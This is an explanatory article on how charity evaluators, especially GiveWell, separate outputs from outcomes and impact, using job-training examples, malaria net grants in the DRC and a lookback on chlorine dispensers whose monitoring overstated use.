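# Outputs versus outcomes: how GiveWell and the evaluation field judge what charities achieve

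## Separating what a charity delivers from what changes

GiveWell, a charity evaluator founded in 2007, researches aid programmes and recommends a small number of charities to donors. Its test for a charity goes back to its 2009 blog post *"Did it happen?" and "did it work?"*, which asked whether a charity carries out its project and whether the project improves people's lives. GiveWell thought that donors in most areas of charity worry too much about the first question. They ask about theft and overheads, and assume that money spent as promised does good. GiveWell pointed to a list of failed programmes whose staff had apparently run them quite competently, but whose clients were no better off.

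GiveWell's *Criteria for investigating a charity* applies the same test. GiveWell wants good grounds for believing that a charity has improved people's lives, "not simply that it carried out its activities as intended", though the kind of evidence it looks for varies by programme type. An early GiveWell blogger complained that charities kept using the word "success" for mosquito nets purchased, children enrolled in an after-school club, or even dollars spent.

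Delivery still matters. In the 2009 post GiveWell argued that "did it happen?" is a more important question in international aid than in domestic charity, because board members and major donors can rarely visit, goods go missing on the way, and many of the medical programmes already have strong proof behind them. Informal spot-checks can largely answer that question. Answering "did it work?" requires comparing what happened to clients with what would have happened without the programme, which is much harder to do.

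Professional evaluators have older terms for nearly the same distinction. Outputs are what a charity delivers, and outcomes are what changes for people afterwards. The distinctions differ slightly because answering "did it work?" also requires knowing whether the charity caused the change, and an outcome can improve for other reasons.

### The chain from money to changed lives

Evaluators usually set the terms out in order. The right-hand column here follows an invented charity that trains unemployed people.

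| Term | Meaning | Job-training example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input | Money, staff time or materials that go into a programme | $400,000, four trainers, a rented classroom |
| Activity | What the organisation does with its inputs | A twelve-week course in warehouse work |
| Output | What the activities directly produce or deliver | 200 people trained |
| Intermediate outcome | A change on the way to the one that matters in itself | Trainees have skills that local employers want, and apply for jobs |
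| Final outcome | The change that people value for its own sake | 120 of the 200 in work a year later |

Draw arrows down that column, write the assumptions beside them, and the result is a logic model. Two more terms do not fit in the column. The counterfactual is what would have happened without the programme. Impact is the part of an outcome that the programme caused. Suppose that 100 of the 120 would have found work anyway. Then

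impact = outcome with the programme − outcome without it = 120 − 100 = 20 people.

The charity can truthfully report a cost of $2,000 per person trained, or about $3,300 per trainee in work. But a donor who wants to know what the $400,000 achieved needs the cost per additional person in work, which is $20,000.

Ranking charities by outcomes can also put them in the wrong order. A rival might spend the same sum on 200 people who have been out of work for years. If 70 have jobs a year later, and 30 of those would have found one without help, its placement rate is 35%, against 60% for the first charity. But its impact is 40 people, twice the first charity's.

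The charity can count its trainees from the register and find the 120 with a telephone survey, but the 100 describes a hypothetical year, so somebody has to estimate it. The Congressional Budget Office, which analyses spending for the US Congress, described a related problem in *Using Performance Measures in the Federal Budget Process* (1993). A job-training programme may ultimately aim to reduce long-term unemployment, but so many other things affect unemployment that agencies have usually counted job placements instead. Perhaps the most effective measure the office found at the six agencies or programmes it studied was the one for federal job training, which checked whether trainees still had jobs 13 weeks after the course ended. Even that measure gave no data on the training's long-term effect.

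### Each arrow is an assumption

Any link in the job-training model can fail. The trainers may quit halfway through. People may sit through the course and learn little, or learn skills that no local firm is hiring for. A trainee who gets a job may have taken one that another applicant would have got, so the trainee gains but unemployment stays the same. The charity could report 200 people trained in all these cases except, perhaps, the first.

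The *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (OECD and Islamic Development Bank, 2024) defines assumptions of this kind as "(untested)" factors and beliefs on which the logic of a programme rests. A logic model contains no evidence that each step leads to the next, and anyone can draw an equally tidy one for a programme that does nothing.

The W. K. Kellogg Foundation, a large American grantmaker, sees more value in the diagram. *Developing a Basic Logic Model For Your Program*, a chapter of its guide for grantees, suggests that a well-crafted model can support a reasonable claim that the programme contributed to a change, since proof is seldom attainable in a real community. The chapter's own example counts against this. An invented town opens a free clinic to cut emergency-room visits by uninsured people. If the visits fall, the clinic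 may be the reason, but Kellogg notes that uninsured residents may have moved away or local employers may have begun to offer insurance, and the diagram looks the same whichever explanation is true.

A model is still useful because it shows what to check and when. *Outputs, Outcomes and Impact* (2023), by INTRAC, a British non-profit that trains charities in evaluation, gives the example of a project that hands out seeds to farmers. Staff can still change course if they check early on whether farmers have planted the seeds, but if they measure only living standards at the end, they will learn of any failure too late to fix it.

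Even when a mosquito net programme works, the number of nets delivered (the output) can be far larger than the number of lives saved (the final outcome). GiveWell (2021, last updated November 2025) estimates that the Against Malaria Foundation delivers a net for about $6 and saves a life for about $5,500, which is roughly 900 nets for each life. GiveWell listed the reasons in an April 2023 version of the page. Nets develop holes, and mosquitoes develop resistance to the insecticide. Some households leave the net unused or hang it badly, and mosquitoes also bite people who are not in bed. Most recipients would have survived without a net, and another funder might have supplied nets if the charity had not.

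The loss also varies from place to place, so cost per output is a poor guide to cost per outcome. In March 2020 GiveWell made two grants to Malaria Consortium, which gives children preventive malaria medicine. Treating a child cost $8 in Chad and $6 in Burkina Faso, while saving a life cost an estimated $8,000 in Chad and $2,000 in Burkina Faso. GiveWell attributed the difference in cost per life saved largely to higher malaria mortality in Burkina Faso.

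### Where the vocabulary came from

The chain's ancestor, the logical framework, predates GiveWell by about forty years. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) commissioned it around 1969. According to a guide on the agency's website, *The Logical Framework*, even members of a project team often disagreed about what their project was for, so evaluators judged results by their own standards, and their findings caused more arguments. Leon Rosenberg and Lawrence Posner of the consultancy Practical Concepts Incorporated designed a four-by-four grid to prevent this. Planners had to write down in advance what they would deliver, what purpose that would serve, which indicators (agreed measurements) would show success, and what they were assuming. The grid stayed in use, and a 2012 USAID technical note, also called *The Logical Framework*, lists the World Bank and the British, Swedish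 and Australian aid agencies among its users.

The US Congress wrote the distinction between outputs and outcomes into law in the *Government Performance and Results Act* (1993), which required federal agencies to set annual performance goals and report against them. The Act defines an output measure as "the tabulation, calculation, or recording of activity or effort" and an outcome measure as an assessment of "the results of a program activity compared to its intended purpose".

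Congress had reason to spell this out. The Congressional Budget Office reported that government agencies had usually measured the resources they used and the work they did. When Congress's auditors surveyed 102 federal agencies, most said their measures were based on results, but the auditors' case studies found much less performance measurement than the survey had suggested. The budget office then visited six agencies or programmes with a reputation for measuring performance well and found outcome measures relatively rare even there.

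Harry Hatry of the Urban Institute, a Washington research organisation, commented on the budget office's study and three years later helped to bring the idea to charities. He was one of four writers of United Way of America's *Measuring Program Outcomes* (1996), a manual for the local charities that the United Way fundraising network supports. The manual assumed that these charities already recorded their inputs, activities and outputs and needed help measuring outcomes. Its model, reprinted by the Ohio Domestic Violence Network in *Logic Model Formats* (2011), lists classes taught and participants served as outputs. Outcomes, subtitled "Benefits for People", run from new knowledge and skills, through changed behaviour, to an improved condition. The model has no column for what would have happened anyway. Hendricks, Plantz and Pritchard estimated in *Measuring outcomes of United Way-funded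 programs* (2008) that some 450 local United Ways were by then encouraging about 19,000 agencies to measure outcomes.

Kellogg's guide belongs to the same tradition and adds a practical rule to write down the outcomes before planning the activities. Kellogg had noticed that some grantees reported participants reached and training sessions held as if these were results.

The standard reference for international aid is the OECD glossary, first published in 2002 and revised in 2023. Its definitions differ from those in the 1993 Act. Under the Act, an output measure records effort, so hours of teaching would qualify. The OECD defines outputs as the products, capital goods and services that result from the work, and says they can include new knowledge or skills. An outcome measure under the Act compares results with a purpose, while the OECD defines outcomes as the short-term and medium-term effects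 of outputs, which implies that the outputs caused them.

If the job-training charity had aimed for 110 trainees to be in work and 120 were, it would have beaten its goal under the Act's definition, even if all 120 would have found jobs without its training. A strict reading of the OECD definition would credit the charity only with the jobs its training caused.

### Two sources of confusion

"Impact" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. In Kellogg's model, it means change that occurs seven to ten years after an activity begins. The OECD also reserves "impacts" for higher-level and longer-term effects. When evaluators ask about cause, it means the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the program, however soon that difference appears. The 20 additional people in work after one year are an impact in this causal sense, but a short-term outcome in Kellogg's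 model.

The Congressional Budget Office used "impact" in two senses in a single study. It described measures of impact as covering broad results that an agency may influence but does not achieve alone, and elsewhere it said that nobody knew the "marginal impact" of job training, meaning the difference the training made. The OECD and the Islamic Development Bank acknowledge a similar split over "impact evaluation", which some people use only for studies with an explicit counterfactual. A charity that advertises its impact may therefore have compared trainees with similar untrained people after three months, or it may have followed its graduates for ten years without the comparison needed to judge whether the programme worked.

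The other confusion is over where outputs stop and outcomes begin. A trainee's new skill is an outcome for United Way and can be an output for the OECD. Kellogg contradicts itself by treating counts of patients as outputs and then listing "900 patients served/year" as an example of impact. Some of the disagreement is muddle, but some of it comes from an organisation's place in the chain of results. In INTRAC's example, a well-performed eye operation is an output for a charity whose own surgeons operate, but an outcome for a charity whose output is training another organisation's surgeons.

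Vaccination can likewise be an output or an outcome, depending on the programme. For a health service whose nurses give the injections, a vaccinated child is an output. New Incentives, one of the charities that GiveWell recommends, pays caregivers in Nigeria to bring infants to be vaccinated. The charity delivers money, and the trip to the clinic is a change in behaviour, so a rise in vaccination coverage is an intermediate outcome under the table's definitions. GiveWell nevertheless lists vaccinated infants as the charity's output, because it treats a life saved as the outcome. It also adjusts this output for the counterfactual by counting only infants who would have gone unvaccinated without the programme.

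Cost per output can mislead donors who compare charities. GiveWell estimates that New Incentives spends $146 per additional infant vaccinated, and that Helen Keller Intl spends $2 per child on vitamin A supplements. The first looks about seventy times as expensive, yet GiveWell's estimates of the cost per life saved are $4,500 and $3,500. INTRAC advises against worrying about whether a result is called an output or an outcome, as long as the chain of results makes sense. That seems right for someone running a single programme, but a donor choosing between programmes also needs to know which step in the chain each figure measures and whether it excludes what would have happened anyway.

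## Showing that the programme caused the change

Mothers2Mothers, a charity that supports mothers with HIV, once highlighted a survey in which 93% of the people in its programme kept to their drug treatment, compared with 83% of people outside it. That is a good outcome, but it does not show that the programme worked. GiveWell's *Guide to Impact Analysis* (2009) gives another possible explanation, which evaluators call selection bias: people who choose to join a programme about taking medicine were probably more determined than most to take it anyway.

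A programme with no effect at all could produce exactly these figures. Suppose that 95% of highly motivated patients keep to their treatment, and 75% of the rest. Suppose also that nine in ten participants are highly motivated, but only four in ten non-participants. Then

participants: 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 75% = 93%

non-participants: 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 75% = 83%.

These proportions are made up, but they are consistent with the survey result. Statisticians can adjust for age or income if the survey covered them, but motivation is much harder to record.

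A randomised controlled trial solves the problem by using a lottery to decide which people on a list of eligible people are offered the programme. Researchers later compare everyone in both groups, including those who dropped out. If the groups are large, each will have about the same share of motivated people. If 65% of each group were motivated, both groups in the example would score 88% and the ten-point gap would disappear. If a gap too big to be luck remained, the programme would be the most likely cause.

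In its guide, GiveWell calls trials generally the strongest type of formal evaluation, though it says other evidence can also be persuasive. But one encouraging result may be a fluke or may come from a charity's best project, so GiveWell preferred evaluations in which every major project had an equal chance of selection. A trial that follows only clients will also miss harm to other people, for example if a charity hires a surgeon away from a local hospital.

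Evaluators cannot assign some programmes at random. The non-profit Results for Development advised Tanzania's government on treating children with pneumonia, and the share of health facilities stocking the antibiotic amoxicillin rose from about 50% in 2017 to about 90% in 2022. But the government had already wanted this and had asked for help. In GiveWell's webinar *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), Adam Salisbury of GiveWell explained that staff compared amoxicillin with medicines the grant had not targeted, such as paracetamol and zinc. Stocks of those had risen too, but more slowly, which Salisbury took as some evidence that the advice had helped. This evidence is weaker than a trial's because of selection bias, since a government that singles out amoxicillin for help may have been about to buy more of it anyway.

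### What GiveWell asked of different programmes

GiveWell has not required a trial of every charity. Its guide, last updated in 2013 and now marked as outdated, set a different standard for each type of programme.

| Programme | Evidence GiveWell wanted |
| --- | --- |
| Health | Staff give treatments properly, people use supplies such as nets properly and consistently, or changes in behaviour last. Falls in disease or deaths also counted. |
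| Clean water | The infrastructure stays in repair over the long term, and people have less diarrhoea or better health in some other respect. |
| Education | At a minimum, better attendance, completion rates or exam scores. Ideally, better jobs, earnings or health. |
| Income | Money demonstrably reaches poor people, or clients' incomes and living standards rise, or the charity creates businesses that can cover their own costs. Loans made and repaid did not count. |

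GiveWell required health charities to measure only an intermediate outcome, but water charities had to measure a final one. It reasoned that many health treatments already had extremely strong evidence behind them, whereas clean water may do little for health if hygiene does not also improve. Charities therefore had to measure further along the chain when the outside evidence for the later steps was weaker.

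More recently, GiveWell has compared grants by estimating how much good each does per dollar. Comparing different outcomes also requires value judgements. GiveWell's *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* (July 2025) counts averting a death as about 100 times as valuable as doubling one person's consumption for a year. GiveWell based this ratio partly on a survey of people living in poverty in Ghana and Kenya, and does not regard it as the only reasonable one.

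### From trials to a forecast

GiveWell does not usually run a new trial for each grant. It takes the size of the effect from existing trials, adjusts it for the place, and multiplies it by the number of people who would otherwise have gone without. In outline,

deaths averted = additional people covered × death rate without the programme × proportional reduction in deaths.

For mosquito nets the trial evidence comes from a systematic review that Pryce and colleagues published in 2018. GiveWell's estimate, in GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* (August 2026), is that a year of effective protection cuts a child's risk of dying from malaria by between 24% and 56%, depending on the location. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), GiveWell thinks that about 0.88% of children under five would die of malaria each year without nets. Its model predicts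 that a net campaign there reduces malaria deaths by 28% in the first year. For every 1,000 young children, that is

1,000 × 0.0088 × 0.28 ≈ 2.5 deaths averted.

The number falls in later years as the nets wear out.

In May 2026 GiveWell used this method to approve its largest grant so far, $276 million to the Against Malaria Foundation for net campaigns across the DRC from 2027 to 2029. Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker, is supplying about $212 million of it. GiveWell's grant page, *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026), gives three quantities that a donor might divide the money by.

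| What the grant is expected to achieve | Grant money per unit |
| --- | --- |
| About 92 million nets bought | About $3 per net |
| About 46 million additional nets distributed | About $6 per additional net |
| About 67,000 deaths averted | About $4,100 per death averted |

The $3 figure understates the full cost of a net because other funders will pay part of the distribution costs. For a smaller DRC grant in June 2024, GiveWell estimated that each net would cost about $2.38 to buy and $3.10 to deliver.

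GiveWell counts only half of the 92 million nets as additional, mainly because the Global Fund would have bought and delivered nets without the grant. GiveWell expects the Global Fund, historically the main funder of net campaigns in the DRC, to spend about $115 million there either way. The grant lets the Global Fund spend the whole sum on delivery, mostly of nets that GiveWell has paid for, instead of using some of it to buy nets. GiveWell does expect that about 16 of the country's 26 provinces would have had no mass campaign in those years without its money.

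All of these figures are forecasts, as is GiveWell's estimate that the money it directed in 2025 will save 86,000 lives. GiveWell's main worry about the DRC grant is that other funders may cut their malaria spending once GiveWell is paying for roughly two-thirds of the campaigns. If they do, the grant would increase the total number of nets by fewer than 46 million, and each death averted would cost more.

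The death rates are also uncertain. GiveWell estimates that malaria contributes to 56% of deaths among young children in the DRC, but says this could plausibly be off by 30% in either direction. A study in Sierra Leone that took tissue samples after death found malaria in the causal chain of 43% of the child deaths it examined. If 43% were right for the DRC and nothing else changed, the 67,000 would fall to about 52,000. GiveWell's best guess is that the grant is 16 times as cost-effective as its benchmark, but the middle half of the results in its sensitivity analysis runs from 5.4 to 20.8 times, and the low end of that range is below the funding bar of 6.

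### Modelled deaths and measured deaths

Some critics object that GiveWell models the deaths its charities avert and never counts them. The charities count nets and survey households about using them, and GiveWell uses a spreadsheet to estimate how many deaths this averts. If the mosquitoes, nets or children differ from those in the trials in a way GiveWell has not allowed for, the estimate will be wrong without anyone noticing.

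Estimates of deaths averted can depend heavily on the choice of inputs. An online critique, *Concerns about AMF from GiveWell reading—Part 3*, recalculated an earlier GiveWell estimate of 2.72 deaths averted per 1,000 years of net coverage. It kept GiveWell's figures for the effect of a net and for problems such as non-use, but assumed a lower death rate without nets and dropped an upward adjustment for malaria's share of deaths. These changes lowered the estimate to 0.98.

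Nobody can count averted deaths directly, because the children who would have died cannot be told apart from the others. Researchers can check whether fewer children die after net campaigns than would be expected, and GiveWell has now done this in the DRC. Campaigns reach the provinces at different times, and a national household survey in 2023–24 asked women about the births and deaths of their children. This makes it possible to compare children born shortly before a campaign, when the old nets have worn out, with children born in the same province shortly after it. Parents do not plan births around net campaigns, and the GiveWell researcher Steven Brownstone said in an April 2026 podcast that even GiveWell, which helps to pay for the campaigns, cannot predict their dates well. Whether a child is born before or after a campaign is therefore close to random, and comparing children within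 a province removes any lasting differences between provinces.

GiveWell took the idea from Dolan, BenYishay and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of an insecticide treated bednet campaign on all-cause child mortality*. They used survey data on 52,656 children to study earlier campaigns in the DRC. They found a large fall in deaths in rural areas where conditions favour malaria, but detected no effect in areas where conditions favour it less.

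GiveWell has published two quite different results from its own analysis. Its recap of the June webinar, GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better*, says that the campaigns reduced the risk of child death by about 25%. The figure in GiveWell's *Footnotes for “Our Largest Grant To Date”*, from August, is 16%, with a confidence interval that includes zero. (A 95% confidence interval is, roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well.)

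| Analysis | Fall in child deaths from all causes | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dolan and colleagues, rural high-malaria areas | 41% (3.7 percentage points) | Fall of 1.3 to 6.0 points |
| GiveWell, April 2026, risk of death with and without protection from a campaign | 27% | Fall of 8% to 32% |
| GiveWell, August 2026, children born in the year after a campaign, rural high-malaria areas | 16% (1.3 percentage points) | Fall of 2.8 points to rise of 0.3 |

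The "about 25%" appears to be the April result, rounded. That result came from a Cox model, which estimates how much a factor changes the risk of dying at any given moment. It counts a child as protected from the day the campaign arrives, even if the child was born earlier. The August analysis compares whole groups of children by date of birth. Children born just before a campaign also receive nets when it comes, so both groups get some protection and the gap between them should be smaller. This probably explains part of the difference between the April and August results, though GiveWell has not said how much. The April interval is also unusually asymmetric around 27% for a model of this kind, and since Brownstone gave the figures in conversation, one of them may be a mistake.

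The smaller estimate fits GiveWell's model better. The model predicts a 28% fall in malaria deaths in the first year. GiveWell thinks malaria may cause up to half of all child deaths in these rural areas, so deaths from all causes should fall by at most about 14%. The 16% estimate is close to that, while 27% is nearly twice as high. Yet at the webinar Alex Cohen, a GiveWell programme director, said that GiveWell had expected child mortality to fall by about 25% and had found very nearly that. Cohen seems to have compared a prediction about malaria deaths with a finding about all deaths. Brownstone had warned in April of a different problem, that the prediction and the finding were not quite comparable because the analysis combines the first and second years after a campaign.

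The August result is weak on its own. Its confidence interval includes both an effect twice as large as the estimate and no effect at all (p = 0.107). GiveWell's article on the grant nevertheless has the heading "Nets significantly reduce child deaths in DRC". A joint test of all the groups born after campaigns gives that claim some support (p = 0.021), but it is little help in estimating the size of the effect. GiveWell has hired an independent researcher to repeat the analysis and intends to submit it for peer review.

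Together with the earlier study, this is reasonable evidence that net campaigns in the DRC prevent child deaths. It is poor evidence of how many, so that number still has to come from the trials. The analysis also covers only part of the forecast, because comparing children with and without a recent campaign cannot show whether a campaign would have taken place without GiveWell's money, which the 46 million figure depends on.

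Until 2026, the critics had a fair point about nets in the DRC. Cohen said that the survey data and the idea had been available for some time, but that GiveWell had lacked the staff to pursue it. Claude Code, an AI programming tool, helped make the work feasible.

### When counting outputs is enough

A charity could not have done this analysis with its own records. Even a national survey produced an interval that includes zero, and a small organisation that measured deaths among its own clients would mostly pick up random variation. This is a good practical reason to let some charities report only outputs. GiveWell's old guide took a similar approach to vaccines, which researchers have tested so thoroughly that GiveWell was willing to assume that successful vaccination improves health.

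In *What Impact?* (2014), Ebrahim and Rangan argue more generally that some organisations would do better to measure outputs, or outcomes for individuals, than lasting changes in society, and that funders are in the best position to measure the wider effects. They give the example of emergency relief by organisations such as the Red Cross. In the Tufts Now interview *Making Social Change Efforts More Effective* (2019), Ebrahim gave the example of an ambulance service, which should be accountable for arriving quickly (within 9 to 12 minutes for a cardiac emergency) and providing care of a standard quality on the way to hospital.

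Ebrahim's *Measuring Social Change* (2019) argues that what an organisation should measure depends on how uncertain cause and effect are and how much control the organisation has over outcomes. The blog post *Is it ok to measure outputs?*, written from a funder's point of view, similarly says that measuring outputs is enough if the organisation delivers a specific product or service for an immediate need, and if that product or service probably leads to the wider outcome.

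The ambulance service passes this test easily, because doctors know that fast treatment saves heart patients and the crew can't control what happens after patients reach the hospital. It also helps that one of the two measures covers quality, since a service judged only on speed could arrive on time and treat people badly.

Nets seem to pass as well, since they are a specific product and many trials support them. But a donor who counted only the nets delivered in the DRC would miss that about half of the 92 million are not additional, and that nets wear out quickly there. GiveWell found that more than 80% of children under one slept under a net in the months after a campaign, about 50% two years later, and about 20% after three years. It is therefore paying for more frequent campaigns in up to five provinces. It has also set aside $9 million for surveys to check whether nets reach households,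 hang properly and stay usable.

So Ebrahim and Rangan seem right about what a charity should answer for, as long as someone else checks the rest of the chain. In the DRC, the Against Malaria Foundation can answer for nets delivered and used, while GiveWell studies deaths and estimates what other funders would have done.

Evaluators also have to keep checking whether old trials still apply. Vitamin A supplements have unusually strong trial evidence, but GiveWell is still unsure how well trials from decades ago apply today, and whether journals were more likely to publish the favourable ones. In eastern and southern Africa, malaria parasites have become widely resistant to one of the drugs used in seasonal preventive treatment. A charity there could give every child the right pills on the right day and still protect fewer children than the older trials suggest, so GiveWell is supporting a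 new randomised trial in Malawi.

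## Checking afterwards whether the expected change happened

In 2025 GiveWell began publishing reviews of its past grants, which it calls lookbacks. *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* describes the method. Two or three years after a grant, staff compare what the programme cost and how many people it reached with the original projections. They then build a new cost-effectiveness model from the actual figures and anything GiveWell has since learned about the disease or the treatment, and compare its result with the old one.

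Most of the data come from the charity's own monitoring, though staff also speak to government officials and other people who know the programme. When a lookback includes a number of deaths averted, staff have usually calculated it from the number of people reached, which makes it a second forecast with better inputs. At GiveWell's June 2026 webinar, Alex Cohen said that staff reviewing the vaccination charity New Incentives had its enrolment records but no new trial, so they extrapolated from an older one. The analysis of child deaths after net campaigns in the DRC is an exception.

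### The chlorine dispensers

Chlorine dispensers are tanks that stand beside wells and other shared water points in rural areas. People turn a valve to release a dose of chlorine into a jerrycan, then fill the can with water. In January 2022 GiveWell recommended up to $64.7 million for the charity Evidence Action to run dispensers in Kenya, Uganda and Malawi, and to install about 24,000 more in Uganda and Malawi. GiveWell thought the grant would do about seven times as much good per dollar as its benchmark, giving cash to poor people. It also wrote on the grant page, *Evidence Action's Dispensers for Safe Water program*, that it expected "high-quality monitoring and evaluation data" from the charity.

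By the end of 2023 the grant seemed to be going slightly better than planned. Evidence Action had spent 92% of the expected sum and had more dispensers in place than projected. Its routine monitoring also showed more users than projected. The last column below comes from GiveWell's *Lookback* on the grant, published in September 2025. A later survey has superseded the *Lookback*'s figures for users and deaths.

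| | Projected in 2022 | Routine monitoring, end of 2023 | Lookback, September 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dispensers | 51,033 | 52,758 | 52,758 |
| Cost in 2022 and 2023 | $30.9 million | $28.5 million | $28.5 million |
| People drinking treated water | 4.7 million | 5.1 million | 3.7 million |
| Deaths averted in 2022 and 2023 | 2,300 | | 1,900 |

The first warning came from a study in Kenya, partly funded by GiveWell, of whether chlorination lowers child mortality. Some of the study villages also had Evidence Action's dispensers, and in March 2024 the researchers and Evidence Action shared a comparison of their data. In the villages that both covered, the study implied that about a third as many people were drinking chlorinated water as Evidence Action's monitoring had shown. The comparison was poor because the data was several years old, the researchers had collected much of it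 at the height of the pandemic, and the two methods differed.

Evidence Action therefore ran two surveys side by side in 69 Kenyan villages in late 2024. Its own staff repeated their usual monitoring, while independent interviewers tried to visit every household. Evidence Action concluded that about 566,000 people in Kenya were using the dispensers, not 898,000. It had slightly undercounted the people with access to a dispenser, but had estimated that 44% of households used them when the true figure was probably closer to 24%. It decided to close 56% of its Kenyan programme. GiveWell had already decided not to renew its funding there, mainly because it had less money relative to the opportunities available and had raised its bar for funding.

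In its September 2025 lookback, GiveWell applied Evidence Action's 40% cut to Kenya. It assumed a 25% cut for Uganda and Malawi, where it had no direct evidence of a problem. These cuts produced the figure of 3.7 million users and lowered the grant's estimated cost-effectiveness from seven times the benchmark to five. GiveWell called the 25% extremely rough and had already commissioned a survey to replace it.

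The 25% was far too small. The Development Innovation Lab at the University of Chicago designed the new survey, and the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action collected the data. GiveWell's *Chlorine Coverage Surveys in Malawi and Uganda* describes a plan to visit about 5,100 households in 160 villages. *Following the evidence, even when it's hard*, published by Evidence Action, reports that about 70% fewer people had detectable chlorine in their water than Evidence Action's monitoring had indicated. On its podcast in February 2026, GiveWell said the two countries had just under 2 million users, rather than the 5 million it had previously believed. (The 5 million looks too high for two countries, since the 5.1 million in the lookback included Kenya.) Adding Kenya's 566,000 gives a total of at most about 2.6 million for all three countries, so the estimate of 1,900 deaths averted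 must be too high as well.

### How the monitoring went wrong

Roughly every three months, Evidence Action picked water points at random and sent one of its own surveyors to each, unannounced. The surveyor asked the local promoter, a volunteer who looks after the dispenser and encourages people to use it, to list the households that drew water there. They chose four of these households at random, asked each for some stored drinking water and added a chemical that turns pink if chlorine is present. The surveyor then matched the shade by eye to a colour wheel.

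The households were not a fair sample. Promoters knew the dispenser's regular users best, and Evidence Action found that its sampling missed households that had given up chlorinating or had never started. The surveyors also chose the households on paper, so nobody could check that they had visited the right ones. Erin Crossett, who leads GiveWell's water team, suggested that a surveyor who found nobody at home might have tried next door.

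Reading the colour required judgement. GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 25* notes that lighting and background colours can change the result, and Crossett found in India that the reflection of a red shirt made the water look pinker. In the independent survey, about 40% of the positive readings were at 0.2 milligrams per litre, the faintest shade on the wheel. When Evidence Action began requiring surveyors to submit photographs of their tests for review, the measured chlorination rate fell by 20 percentage points.

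The choice of households probably caused more of the overstatement than misreading of the colour wheel. In Evidence Action's monitoring, 66% of people said that they used the dispenser, compared with about 30% in the independent survey. Misread tests cannot explain that gap, because both figures come from people's answers. Taken at face value, the gap amounts to an overstatement by a factor of 2.2 (66 ÷ 30). A 70% shortfall means that the monitoring overstated the number of users by a factor of about 3.3 overall (1 ÷ 0.3), which leaves a factor of about 1.5 for everything else. This split is rough, since people may also answer differently when the person asking works for the programme.

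Evidence Action and GiveWell explain the discrepancy slightly differently. Evidence Action says that the main failure was structural, because its monitoring was not independent enough of the programme. At the webinar Julie Faller, a GiveWell programme director, said that most of the discrepancy came from surveyors departing from the written protocol. The two explanations are compatible, because the protocol told staff to choose households at random but Evidence Action's checks did not test whether they did. Supervisors telephoned 5–10% of the surveyed households, and analysts looked at GPS coordinates and timestamps. These methods can detect an invented visit, but not a real visit to the wrong house.

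GiveWell had read the protocol before making the grant, and Evidence Action had adopted GiveWell's suggestions. GiveWell had also made 13 forecasts about the grant. Six of the seven about monitoring data came true, but several of these were forecasts of what Evidence Action's monitoring would report, so they could come true even if the monitoring was wrong. For example, GiveWell forecast that adoption in the new areas would be close to adoption in the old ones. It scored this forecast as correct, but noted that it now thinks the adoption figures are too high, at least in Kenya.

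The output figures held up, since Evidence Action had installed the dispensers within budget. But the number of people drinking treated water, an intermediate outcome of the kind evaluators tell charities to report, was wrong by a factor of three. A donor should therefore ask who collected an outcome figure and how much judgement it took. Crossett pointed out that a surveyor can see whether a net is hanging over a bed, whereas a surveyor hoping for a positive result may read a very pale pink in a water test as one.

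The independent surveyors in Uganda and Malawi had no stake in the result, but their estimate is uncertain too, because they were due to use the same colour wheels, with digital meters for only some of the tests. The survey cost about $926,000, or 1.4% of the original grant. Elie Hassenfeld, GiveWell's chief executive, called it a mistake not to have paid for such a check earlier. GiveWell still thinks the 2022 grant was reasonable given what it knew then. Its recent safe-water grants all include external surveys.

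### Why few people used the dispensers

About 30% of the dispensers in the independent survey had no chlorine. Evidence Action first blamed its supply chain, but withdrew that explanation in March 2026 because broken parts or its system for refilling remote dispensers may also have been responsible.

Empty tanks can explain only part of the shortfall. GiveWell had expected about 55% of people at these water points to chlorinate. If 30% of the tanks were empty and nobody at those water points chlorinated, the rate would still have been about 39%. Actual use was roughly a third of what Evidence Action had measured, or under 20%. Some families chose not to chlorinate even when there was a full, working dispenser at the well, and others found a way to chlorinate when the dispenser was empty. Evidence Action suspects the main difficulty is getting people to take an extra step every time they fetch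 water, and lists the taste and smell of chlorine among the known obstacles. Faller said GiveWell does not yet have a satisfying answer.

GiveWell declined to renew a grant for Uganda and Malawi because it estimated that the grant would be about twice as cost-effective as its benchmark, and its bar at the time was eight times. Evidence Action instead tests whether a programme can prevent the loss of a year of life to death or illness for less than $690. The figure for Malawi was $1,061, so Evidence Action is closing all of its roughly 16,200 dispensers there over 24 months. In Uganda, it is keeping the more cost-effective 55% of the programme, where the figure was $618. Hundreds of thousands of people will lose their dispensers unless governments or communities take them over.

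None of this is evidence against chlorine itself. GiveWell is considering a pilot in northern Nigeria, where far more children fall ill, so even low use might prevent enough deaths to justify the cost. It also has not settled how much chlorination reduces mortality, and the grant was never going to provide data on that. Its best guess in the lookback was that the programme cut deaths among children under five by about 6%, with the middle half of its estimates between 3% and 10%.

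### Three other lookbacks

The first lookbacks that GiveWell published had opposite results. It now thinks its initial $17 million grant to New Incentives averted about 7,900 deaths, compared with the 4,300 it had predicted. The charity spent about $20 per child enrolled instead of the expected $40, so the money reached roughly twice as many children. GiveWell attributes the lower cost to economies of scale, the charity's efforts to save money and a fall in the value of the Nigerian currency, but has not worked out how much each contributed. Their relative contributions matter for future grants because a charity cannot count on another devaluation.

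GiveWell had predicted that Helen Keller Intl's vitamin A programme in Nigeria would avert 2,200 deaths, and now estimates that it averted 450. Surveys showed that a high proportion of children received the supplements, although GiveWell has some doubts about the survey methods. The estimate fell because new data suggested that fewer children lacked vitamin A than GiveWell had assumed, and that more would have received supplements without the campaigns. Even perfect monitoring of the charity's work would not have revealed either of these errors. GiveWell now plans to look for more chances to survey coverage before a campaign starts.

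GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025) on New Incentives originally attributed about 27,000 averted deaths to the roughly $120 million GiveWell had directed to the charity. Twelve days after publicising the result, GiveWell found an error in its estimate of the cost per death averted and raised the total to about 45,000. It also decided that the headline had been misleading, because the charity had not yet spent all the money or enrolled all the infants. The 7,900 figure covers only the first grant, so it is a fairer test of the original forecast.

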